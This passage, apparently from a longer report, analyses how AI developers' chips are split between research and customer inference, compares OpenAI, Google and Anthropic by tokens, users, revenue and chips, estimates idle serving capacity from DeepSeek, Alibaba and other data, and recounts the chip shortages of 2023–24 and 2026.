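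Those copies belong to several models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its new Astra class of models to high-security research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers what happened to the chips in the RL work that the company analyzed. Over the next week the number assigned to Astra fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other classes rose by 17%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. If A is Astra's allocation before the restriction and B is everyone else's:

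0.17 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.59 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra therefore had only about a quarter of these chips even before August 7, although OpenAI had already tightened its rules for RL in July.

### The company's own agents

OpenAI has published the most about how much its staff use its models. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The median in late March was $14, according to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026). OpenAI also found that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of Codex, its coding agent, rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal.

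The research organization's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for each workday of human labor. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work. The Rundown AI points out that running time is not the same as useful research, and that customer prices don't show what the inference costs OpenAI.

OpenAI doesn't give a total, but these figures allow a rough guess. If daily use per researcher follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few heavy users account for much of the total, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply an average of about $3,800. Use by a thousand researchers would then come to about $1.4 billion a year at customer prices. That is just under 3% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on computing in 2026. OpenAI's own cost would be lower than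 the customer price.

Internal agents therefore probably used only a small share of OpenAI's chips in the summer of 2026, unless the company has many thousands of researchers. That share may not stay small, because the median researcher's use grew about fortyfold in under five months. On the same assumptions, another fortyfold rise would cost more at customer prices than OpenAI's entire computing budget.

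Large groups of agents can be cheap to run. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. Even if every token had been billed at $50 per million, the output price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, the run would have cost $10,500. One of OpenAI's heavier users uses that much in a day and a half.

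Agents also increase demand for chips indirectly, by helping researchers run more experiments. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had many more chips than a year earlier.

### Google and Meta

At Google and Meta, the companies' other businesses take a large part of the chips before the AI laboratories receive any. Epoch AI reports that Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025, and that just over half would in 2026. It is unclear whether Google was measuring chips, power or money.

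The cloud half is not all lost to Google DeepMind, because it includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini took about 35% of the cloud half, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products took about 57% of the other half. The median estimates imply this division at the end of 2025:

| Use of Google's working AI chips | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud: businesses' use of Gemini | 18% |
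| Cloud: chips rented out, and other companies' models | 32% |
| Internal: DeepMind research and consumer use of Gemini | 28% |
| Internal: advertising, recommendations and other products | 22% |

DeepMind's two parts total 46%, with a 90% range of 32% to 67%. Epoch AI says the estimate involves significant guesswork. SemiAnalysis has put DeepMind's training and research alone at about 40% of Google's computing. That would leave only about 10% for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business, which looks too low.

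Google's accounts provide weak evidence of how it divides its chips. Google spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Epoch AI infers from this that DeepMind used roughly a million H100e for research, which would be more than half of its allocation.

The evidence for Meta's roughly even split between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025 is weak. It includes offhand podcast remarks that put recommender systems at 50–60%, and SemiAnalysis's estimate that Meta's frontier laboratory received about half of the computing power Meta added that year. Epoch AI's median estimate of the laboratory's share is 52%, but its 90% range is 33% to 81%.

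Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems. Recommender systems may still have received less than half of the AI spending, because some of the capital spending had nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business. If the 30% not spent on AI all counted as core business, recommender systems would have received the remaining 21%, which is 30% of the AI spending. Meta began to favor frontier AI much more strongly later in 2025, so its AI laboratory may well have more than half of the company's AI chips by now.

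### The part that serves customers

An AI system used only to serve customers would have at most about half of its developer's chips, or perhaps 60% if the lower estimate of Anthropic's margins is right. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were about 5% of the AI chips installed worldwide. A single model would usually have fewer, because developers sell several models at once. Anthropic's current models, for example, include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

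The developer may not control all of these chips either. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue now comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compared with an estimated 20–25% of its inference revenue in 2025. However, a model also runs on part of the research half if its developer uses it for RL, synthetic data and internal agents.

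## How is demand for running models spread among rival providers?

The ranking of developers by demand depends on how demand is measured. OpenAI has the most users, Anthropic probably earns the most from selling access to models, and Google reports the most tokens. None of these figures directly measures how many chips a developer's models use, because the computing needed per user, dollar or token varies widely.

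### Tokens

Google publishes the broadest count of tokens processed, covering all its products. The total was 980 trillion a month in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion by October, according to Google's *Q3 earnings call*. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reported over 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026, which is about 74 billion a minute.

Only part of this is demand from other companies, whose software reaches the models through application programming interfaces (APIs). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's APIs handled 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026 and 22 billion in the second, which would be 22–30% of the May total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, including the AI summaries in search results, which use tokens even when the searcher didn't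 choose to use an AI model.

OpenAI's API traffic was close to Google's until at least early 2026. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, when Google's APIs were processing 7 billion. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion. Google's APIs have since reached nearly 32 billion.

These API figures leave out ChatGPT, which probably handles more tokens than OpenAI's API. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day in September 2025. At Epoch's assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message, that is about 16 trillion tokens a day, compared with 8.6 trillion for the API in October.

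Anthropic's token count is unknown, and its revenue does little to narrow down its rank. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $183 million a day. That would pay for 91 trillion tokens a day at an average price of $2 per million tokens, or 18 trillion at $10. Google's APIs process about 46 trillion a day, so Anthropic could be far ahead of Google or far behind.

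Both averages are plausible, given the prices in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But input that the system has recently processed and stored costs only 25 cents per million, a fortieth of the normal price. An agent that rereads the same files at every step can therefore use an enormous number of tokens cheaply. Newer Claude models also split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones did.

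Speed and model size matter too. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as its GPT-6 Astra, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Customers can pay six times the standard price to run Astra up to eight times faster. The faster service probably uses more chip time per token, because the chips process fewer requests at once.

Token counts can also grow without more chips. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* reports that Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% during 2025. At that rate, the same budget would pay for about 4.5 times as many tokens a year later. Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so if costs kept falling as fast, nearly all of that growth could have come from efficiency.

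### Turning tokens into chips

A provider's lead in tokens can disappear once the size of its models is taken into account. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and each of these active parameters requires about two arithmetic operations. The number of chips needed is therefore roughly:

H100e = tokens per day × 2 × active parameters ÷ (86,400 × 1,979 trillion × utilization)

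Epoch AI assumes that inference runs at 5–30% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and the example below uses 10%. The token counts are for mid-to-late 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day and Google's models 35 trillion. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. The active parameter count for Google is purely illustrative and is based on the assumption that small models handle most of its traffic.

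| | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per day | 35 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Assumed active parameters | 30 billion | 150 billion |
| Operations per day | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips needed (H100e) | 123,000 | 333,000 |

In this example, Google processes nearly twice as many tokens as OpenAI, but OpenAI needs 2.7 times as many chips. The two would need equal numbers of chips if Google's models averaged 81 billion active parameters. If GPT-5 had only 50 billion, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, OpenAI would need 111,000 H100e, slightly fewer than Google.

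The result for OpenAI is reasonable, since Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 480,000 H100e for inference at the time. But the formula is crude because it treats input and output tokens alike, although producing output usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Google counts all tokens processed, which probably include a lot of input.

### Users

By late September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). A month later, Google said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The gap is wider than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

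An independent estimate puts Gemini further behind. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated in June that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, as reported in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Their market shares were 46%, 28% and 10%, and every other company had less than 5%. Google's figure for Gemini in the second quarter was 950 million, over 40% higher than Sensor Tower's, so the two companies were probably counting different things. Sensor Tower's shares imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, which may double-count people who use more than one assistant.

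Counting users treats someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who runs agents all day. OpenAI's agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had over 35 million weekly users in September, or about 3% of ChatGPT's total, but they may use as many tokens as everyone else. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 put the average ChatGPT user at about 20,000 tokens a day. If that average still held, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would use 24 trillion tokens a day. The agent users would match that total if each used about 690,000. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that would take a person an hour, so each user could reach that level by giving an agent one such task a day.

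### Revenue

Anthropic has far fewer users than OpenAI but probably more revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. But Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Rijo reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $4.6 billion it made in all of 2025.

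Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. An estimate by You and Bye puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion a year by the end of August, which would leave nearly $40 billion for OpenAI. This subtraction is rough because Anthropic's revenue was changing fast during the quarter.

Google doesn't report its revenue from Gemini separately. Its cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but that includes rented chips, storage and much else. Some of that revenue comes from Anthropic's payments for TPUs. Google doesn't charge separately for the AI features in its search engine, which support its advertising.

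Revenue is a poor guide to how many chips a provider uses when profit margins differ. Evans's *Ways to think about token pricing* cites widespread reports that inference has gross margins of 40–50%, while SemiAnalysis gives a figure of 85% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each dollar of revenue, a provider with a 45% margin spends nearly four times as much on serving customers as one with an 85% margin.

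The next table gives each provider's figure relative to OpenAI's, which is set at 100. The last row combines Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's chips with estimates of how each developer splits them between research and inference. It leaves out chips that cloud companies themselves use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
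| API tokens, early 2026 | 100 | About 107 | Unknown |
| Assistant users, June 2026 | 100 | 60 | 22 |
| US internet users, 2026 forecast | 100 | 75 | 15 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 100 | Unknown | About 175 |
| Chips for inference, end of 2025 | 100 | About 67 | About 55 |

Even before its revenue grew rapidly in 2026, Anthropic had a much stronger position in chips than you would expect from its user numbers. The estimate for Google is especially weak because it depends on inferring DeepMind's research spending from the company's accounts.

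### Meta, Chinese developers and open-weight models

Other providers' shares are harder to estimate. Meta, for example, offers its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, so a count of separate AI apps could easily miss it. Meta also uses its models mainly in its own products, so its revenue from selling tokens would be a poor measure of how many chips those models occupy.

Chinese developers probably have a larger share of the world's tokens than of its revenue, because low prices can keep a provider's revenue small even when many people use its models. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025, for example, was only about 2% of Anthropic's. Chip supply gives a better upper limit on Chinese developers' share of usage than revenue does. Chinese companies owned perhaps 8% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. Their share of the computing used for inference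 could be higher only if they rented a lot abroad or used an unusually large part of their chips for it.

No single company sees all the demand for open-weight models. A business that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers has no reason to tell DeepSeek how many tokens it uses. Epoch AI thinks demand for these models may be surging, since the best are not far behind the leading closed models. Evans notes that small, old or open models already work well enough for some uses, and that some can run on a company's own machines or a phone. Inference on a phone uses no data center chips.

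The most detailed public data on open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. Its rankings show which models its customers choose, but they leave out use of ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's search summaries. They also leave out companies that buy directly from a developer, buy through a large cloud provider, or run models on their own machines.

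OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. People who use a marketplace probably care about price and want to try different models, so models with many competing hosts suit them especially well. OpenRouter's data may therefore overstate the share of hosted open-weight models and how readily the average customer switches. The data can still provide early signs that developers are interested in a new model.

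### How fast customers switch

AI assistants' market shares changed quickly in 2026. ChatGPT's share of the prompts that Americans typed into seven assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to data Rijo cites from the measurement company Comscore. Comscore didn't publish its panel sizes or margins of error, but a 20-point change in five months is too large to dismiss easily. Sensor Tower's user counts also show ChatGPT's share falling, to below half for the first time (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026).

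Many of these people kept using ChatGPT. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes the fall to people trying rival products and adding them to those they already used. If total prompts grew by more than 40% over those months, ChatGPT handled more prompts in June than in January, despite its smaller share.

Business spending can move even faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It reached $30 billion by the end of March. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Because Anthropic was still growing quickly, the slowdown is better evidence that new spending went elsewhere than that existing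 customers left.

Evans argues that nothing yet ties customers to one provider. Several companies train models with similar methods and data and get similar results, and there is no sign of a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. One company could still pull ahead, but Evans thinks something would have to change first. The supply of chips also slows any rush to a single provider, because a developer that suddenly becomes popular needs more chips to handle the extra requests.

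A developer can shift demand between its own models without customers choosing to switch. On October 9, 2026, Google removed two of the three Gemini models available to free users and left only Flash-Lite, the smallest. A developer can thus change, within a day, which model serves hundreds of millions of people.

### One model's share of inference

OpenAI, which runs the most popular assistant, had roughly 8% of the world's inference chips at the end of 2025, though it handled around 70% of American prompts soon afterwards. The shares differ largely because inference also includes recommender systems, search features and other work that doesn't involve a chatbot.

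Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's total computing power by about 25%, or by 50% at most. All of these added chips run inference, so OpenAI's share of the world's inference chips would rise from 8% to about 12%, or 16% at most. If one model handled half of that inference, it would use 6–8% of the world's inference chips.

That share has probably grown since then. Patel's figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of all chips at the end of 2025 and would have 28% a year later. If the share for one such model grew in proportion, it would have about 9–13% of the world's inference chips by the end of 2026. A developer could roughly double this by moving nearly all its customers to a single model, without gaining any new ones.

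## How much of a serving fleet stands idle?

Some of the chips serving even a popular model sit idle, especially at night. Extra copies of the model could run on this spare capacity without taking chips from paying customers. Estimates of the spare capacity vary widely because people use "utilization" to mean the share of chips assigned to a job, the share of time a chip is busy, or the share of its peak arithmetic speed it reaches. The same fleet can score over 90% on one measure and 10% on another.

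### Assigned, busy and efficient

The largest public record of how a company assigns its chips comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six months of data on 155,410 accelerators shared by 81 Alibaba departments. On average, jobs held 93% of the capacity.

A chip with a job isn't always working on it, because the program may be waiting for data, another chip or the next request. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second in a large academic cluster and found that the GPUs were nearly inactive for 19.7% of the time that jobs were running on them. The cluster ran many kinds of work, so the figure for a serving fleet could be quite different.

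Busy chips also do much less arithmetic than their ratings allow. Epoch AI based its range of 5–30% of peak for inference partly on its own estimates for two models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek itself has published enough data for a direct calculation. DeepSeek's *Day 6* covers 24 hours in late February 2025, when the company served its V3 and R1 models from an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each. The models received 608 billion tokens of input, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 342 billion of them. The models also produced 168 billion tokens of output. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, according to DeepSeek (2024), and R1 is the same size. At two operations per parameter:

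operations = (608 − 342 + 168) billion × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²²

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same 8-bit rating. The 1,814 chips could have performed 3.1 × 10²³ operations in a day, and DeepSeek achieved about 10% of that. The true figure is higher, because the calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The 10% estimate supports Epoch AI's range, but not independently, since Epoch AI also used DeepSeek-R1 to set it.

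The three measures multiply together:

share of peak arithmetic = share assigned × share of that time busy × share of peak while busy

For example, if a fleet had every chip assigned, kept the chips busy 80% of the time, and reached 13% of peak while they were busy, it would achieve 100% × 80% × 13%, or about 10% of its peak arithmetic. For the result to span Epoch AI's whole range, the rate while busy would have to vary from 6% to 38% of peak.

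Monitoring software can also mislead. A common counter is "SM utilization", named after the streaming multiprocessors that do a GPU's work. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that Nvidia's version measures how much work passes through the processors' pipelines, not how long the chip has work loaded or how much useful matrix multiplication it does. At Alibaba, median SM utilization for jobs answering live requests was only 6%. If Alibaba used a similar counter, the chips were not necessarily idle the other 94% of the time.

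That 6% is also a poor guide to chatbots, because recommender systems and other older kinds of model accounted for about 70% of the GPU time Alibaba spent on live requests. The comparable figure for its Qwen language models was a median of 26%.

### Daily cycles and headroom

Demand varies during the day, so an operator with a fixed serving fleet has to size it for the busiest hour. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) examined 30 days of traffic on a public inference marketplace, where the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. A fleet just big enough for the peak would use 69% of its serving capacity on average, and 62% of the fleet would be spare in the quietest hour. With a 10% safety margin, average use would be 63%. Serving capacity here means the number of tokens the fleet can handle, which is far below what its peak arithmetic speed would suggest.

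This pattern predates the chatbot boom. *Aryl* (2022) describes an inference cluster that was nearly 95% in use during its four busiest hours, at night, but averaged about 65%.

DeepSeek's serving fleet varied less. It peaked at 278 machines, so the average was 226.75 ÷ 278, or 82% of the peak.

| System | What the figure counts | Average as a share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, one day in 2025 | Machines assigned to serving | 82% |
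| Public marketplace, 30 days | Tokens per hour | 69% |
| *Aryl* cluster, 2022 | Share of the cluster in use | 68% |

On average, DeepSeek had 51 fewer machines serving users than at the peak. That is 410 chips, or 18% of the peak number, and it adds up to about 9,800 chip-hours over the day.

The 18% probably understates how much demand fell at night, because it counts machines rather than requests, and the machines still assigned to serving may have had less to do. DeepSeek also ran the output stage in groups of 18 machines, which makes small adjustments difficult. At the busiest times, it used all its machines for inference, so demand may have exceeded what 278 machines could serve. That would also make the cycle look flatter than it was. The data cover a single day at one company. A service with users spread evenly around the world would probably have a smaller daily cycle.

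Operators also need spare capacity for bursts lasting seconds or minutes, because loading a large model onto more chips can take too long. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) tested how much is enough, using two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on its own A100 chip. The two copies could produce 475 tokens per second while starting each reply within 2.5 seconds and then averaging no more than 50 milliseconds per token. It then replayed the ups and downs in demand from three 15-minute periods in BurstGPT, a public record of requests. The results supported keeping 10% of capacity free.

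The test covered only three periods and two chips, and some services need much more spare capacity. In the simulations in *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a fleet at only 30% utilization could still miss its target of starting 99% of replies within a set time. A few very long requests can delay the short ones behind them, even if the chips are idle most of the time.

Better forecasting can reduce the spare capacity a serving fleet needs. *SageServe* (2025) tested a system that predicts demand and adjusts the number of copies of each model in each region. On a week of Microsoft's traffic, with over 10 million requests, the system cut GPU-hours by 25%. With good enough forecasts, Microsoft could have used that serving capacity for something else.

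### Chips held for rarely used models

A cloud company that offers hundreds of models needs some chips ready for each one, including those that hardly anyone uses. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the least popular 94% of the 779 models in Alibaba's model marketplace received 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

The sample covers one hour, according to slides by Xiang and colleagues, and contains 167.6 million requests. Each GPU assigned to an unpopular model therefore received about one request every eight seconds. The other GPUs each received nearly two per second, or about 16 times as many.

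These GPUs are hard to share because language models take so long to answer. Suppose that requests for each of M models arrive at random, λ times per second, and each takes T seconds to serve. The expected number of models with a request in progress is:

active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In Alibaba's data, an unpopular model received a request about every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it. With 100 such models, 46 or 47 would be answering requests at any moment. Together they would receive only 3.7 requests per second, which one or two GPUs could often handle if all the requests were for the same model. But a system that waits for each answer to finish before switching models would need 46 or 47 GPUs to avoid long delays.

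Aegaeon, Xiang and colleagues' system, can switch models between tokens. It keeps the paused model's working data so that the answer can continue later, and one GPU can serve up to seven models. In a trial on Alibaba's marketplace, it served dozens of models with 213 GPUs instead of 1,192, a reduction of 82%. The same cut across all the GPUs held for unpopular models would free about 14.5% of the marketplace's fleet. A developer that sells only a few models has much less to gain. But bursts of requests for popular models can exceed the capacity reserved for them, as Xiang and colleagues recorded for one model on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs.

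### Waiting for memory

Memory speed limits decoding more than prefill, and DeepSeek's figures show how much difference this makes. Each machine averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second in decoding. At those speeds, the day's work would take 95 machines for prefill and 131 for decoding, which matches the reported average of about 227.

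If 56% of the input was already stored, as it was for the day as a whole, prefill achieved about 15% of peak arithmetic. Decoding, which occupied more than half of the serving machines, achieved about 7%, even though DeepSeek had designed the system to process very large batches. Both figures exclude attention.

A GPU's memory can be almost fully allocated while its arithmetic units are mostly idle. At Alibaba, generative models answering live requests took up 94% of GPU memory but only 5% of streaming multiprocessor (SM) capacity. Some of that memory may have held no data, because serving software often reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts.

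Other clusters have much more memory to spare for a second model. *Harvest* (2026) cites two weeks of data from a large cloud provider's inference cluster, where mean GPU memory use was 43% and the median was 29%.

### How operators fill the gaps

When demand falls at night, DeepSeek moves machines from serving to research and training, then moves them back for the daytime peak. The 18% gap between its average and its peak was therefore available to its researchers rather than idle. DeepSeek also charged less at night, which encourages customers to move work that can wait to those hours.

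Alibaba rents out temporarily unused chips at a discount, on condition that it can take them back. A department can put a high-priority job on standby for chosen hours in return for a rebate. The scheduler pauses the job's program but keeps it ready to restart, and cheaper jobs use the chips in the meantime. If the department needs the chips back, the cheaper job has up to 60 seconds to save its work before the scheduler shuts it down, though this takes 13 seconds on average. Standby capacity can reach 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and Alibaba uses about 90% of the standby time.

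High-priority jobs alone would hold 68% of Alibaba's capacity, and interruptible jobs raise this to 93%. Many of the interruptible jobs are offline inference, such as testing models or generating data, where nobody is waiting for a reply. Frontier developers run similar inference for research, which could fill much of their own idle capacity too.

Batch work can also share a chip with live requests. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on 8,054 GPUs at Tencent, another large Chinese technology company. When a live request arrives, Valve pauses the batch job within a millisecond. It restarts the job only after the chip has had no live work for twice the longest gap between decoding steps, so that the job doesn't start and stop in the short gap after every token. If the live request needs more memory, Valve takes some from the batch job, which later recalculates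 what it lost.

Valve raised utilization by 34.6%, which Liu and colleagues equate to saving 2,170 GPUs. Live replies took less than 5% longer to start, and later tokens slowed by less than 2%. This is strong evidence that a serving fleet can have a lot of usable time between requests, even when every chip is assigned work.

*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Meiyi Li, 2026) reconstructed Alibaba's electricity use from the same records, and the results show the combined effect of these methods. Power use varied by only about 6% over a typical day. This exaggerates how steady the work was, because chips use a lot of power even when they are doing little. But chips without a job accounted for less than 2% of the power used by the computing equipment.

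### What is left for another workload

Idle capacity is chip time that nobody is using. An additional workload can use it with little effect on anyone else, at least until demand returns. Inefficiently used capacity is harder to take, because the chip already has work and its memory may be full. Inefficient use accounted for almost all of the unused 90% of DeepSeek's peak arithmetic capacity.

An additional workload can use more of this capacity if it runs the same model that customers use, because its requests can join existing batches and share each reading of the parameters. The extra requests still need memory for their own context, and larger batches slow replies to customers. A workload that runs a different model also needs memory for that model's parameters.

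Even completely idle chips may be too scattered to run a large model, which needs many chips with fast connections between them. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's idle Nvidia H20s could have run 15 jobs of 256 GPUs each if location didn't matter, but only four if all the GPUs in each job had to be on the same network switch. For its idle A100s, the number fell from three to zero. Small models that fit on one machine could use many of the leftover chips.

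Taking chips from low-priority jobs would provide more capacity than using idle ones, but the amount varies from hour to hour. Meiyi Li estimates that pausing all of Alibaba's low-priority jobs would cut its workloads' power use by about 12% on average. An operator that wanted to be 95% sure of the capacity for a given hour could count on 71% of the average amount. For a full day, it could count on only 55%.

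OpenAI doesn't publish its daily cycle, but these ratios suggest how much of its fleet might stand idle. Suppose it needed 870,000 H100e, half of its fleet at the end of 2025, to serve customers at the busiest hour. On average, about 160,000 H100e would be free with DeepSeek's ratio of average to peak use, and about 270,000 with the marketplace's. That free capacity would be 9% to 15% of OpenAI's whole fleet, before its researchers used any of it.

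Most of this capacity would be available only when demand was low. A workload that can stop during the day could use a lot of it, if it had priority over the developer's own batch jobs, but one that has to run all day could count on much less. At the busiest hour, a fleet with a 10% safety margin has only about 9% of its serving capacity free, and using that would leave nothing for a sudden burst of customer requests.

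## How has scarce capacity been rationed since 2023?

AI chips have run short twice since the release of ChatGPT, first in 2023 and early 2024, then in 2026. Both times, money alone often wasn't enough to get them. Nvidia chose among its customers, cloud companies favored buyers who would sign multi-year contracts, and AI developers limited how much each subscriber could use.

### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

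OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within months, start-ups, cloud companies and governments were all trying to buy Nvidia's H100 chip. Supply grew quickly, but orders grew faster. Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter ending January 2024.

The main bottleneck was packaging, the step after the processor is made. In an H100, the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. TSMC assembles these parts with a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which few customers had needed in large volumes before. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of demand for CoWoS and expected the shortage to last another year and a half. Memory was scarce too, because one Korean company, SK Hynix,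 made most of the type that the H100 used.

In 2023, Nvidia decided who would get its H100 chips and kept the price lower than it could have, though a higher price would have shortened the queue by driving some buyers away. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that buyers were waiting 8 to 11 months for H100s late that year. In April, resellers on eBay were asking more than $40,000 for one, well above what large customers reportedly paid.

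Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the allocation is also strategic. In an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, Patel says Huang directs chips to neoclouds because Nvidia would be in a weak position if a few hyperscalers, some of which design their own chips, controlled all the computing power. This is an outsider's reading of Nvidia's motives, but it fits the case of CoreWeave, a neocloud that Nvidia had invested in, which received enough H100s to use them as collateral for a $2.3 billion loan in August 2023.

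Rental prices varied widely. Amazon's list price worked out at about $12 an hour for each H100. Some smaller clouds advertised H100s for $2 to $5, but often had none available. Eugene Cheah, who runs the inference company Featherless AI, later recalled a going rate of about $8 for anyone who could find one. Many clouds reserved their chips for customers who would commit to one to three years and, often, pay part of the money up front. For shorter jobs, Amazon introduced a booking system in October 2023. Customers could reserve up to 512 H100s for as long as two weeks, up to eight weeks in advance.

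OpenAI also rationed its own service. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, paying subscribers could send 100 messages every four hours, but within days OpenAI cut this to 25 every three hours. It raised the cap to 50 in July. On November 14, after a surge in demand, it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers, though existing ones kept their access. It reopened sign-ups on December 13.

Academics had little chance of competing with companies for chips, so governments set up separate schemes for them. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time donated by companies and federal agencies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in services. Even if all of that had gone to renting H100s at $4 an hour, it would have covered only about 860 for a year, shared among dozens of projects, while the start-up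 Inflection AI had announced a cluster of 22,000.

### Why it eased

Waiting times had fallen to three or four months by February 2024, according to UBS, a year earlier than Liu's forecast implied. TSMC was on course to more than double its packaging capacity that year. Some companies had also reserved more chips than they needed and began to sublet the surplus. By October 2024, Cheah found several marketplaces offering H100s for less than $2 an hour, a quarter of the earlier rate. Cheah thought good open-weight models had contributed to the fall, because many start-ups no longer needed to train a model from scratch.

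The newest chips were still scarce. Nvidia reportedly had orders for all the Blackwell chips it could make in the following 12 months. A developer could also run short while the wider market had plenty. In March 2025, OpenAI temporarily limited use of a popular new image generator, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its GPUs were "melting".

### The shortage of 2026

H100 rental prices began to rise again in late 2025, though the chip was by then three years old. According to Live in the Future, SemiAnalysis put the average at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up 40% from October, which implies an October average of about $1.70.

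The causes of the shortage were broader than in 2023. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) lists scarce GPUs, surging memory prices, nearly sold-out capacity at TSMC and limited power infrastructure. Apollo invests in AI infrastructure, so it stands to gain from the belief that more is needed, but buyers also reported shortages. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power.

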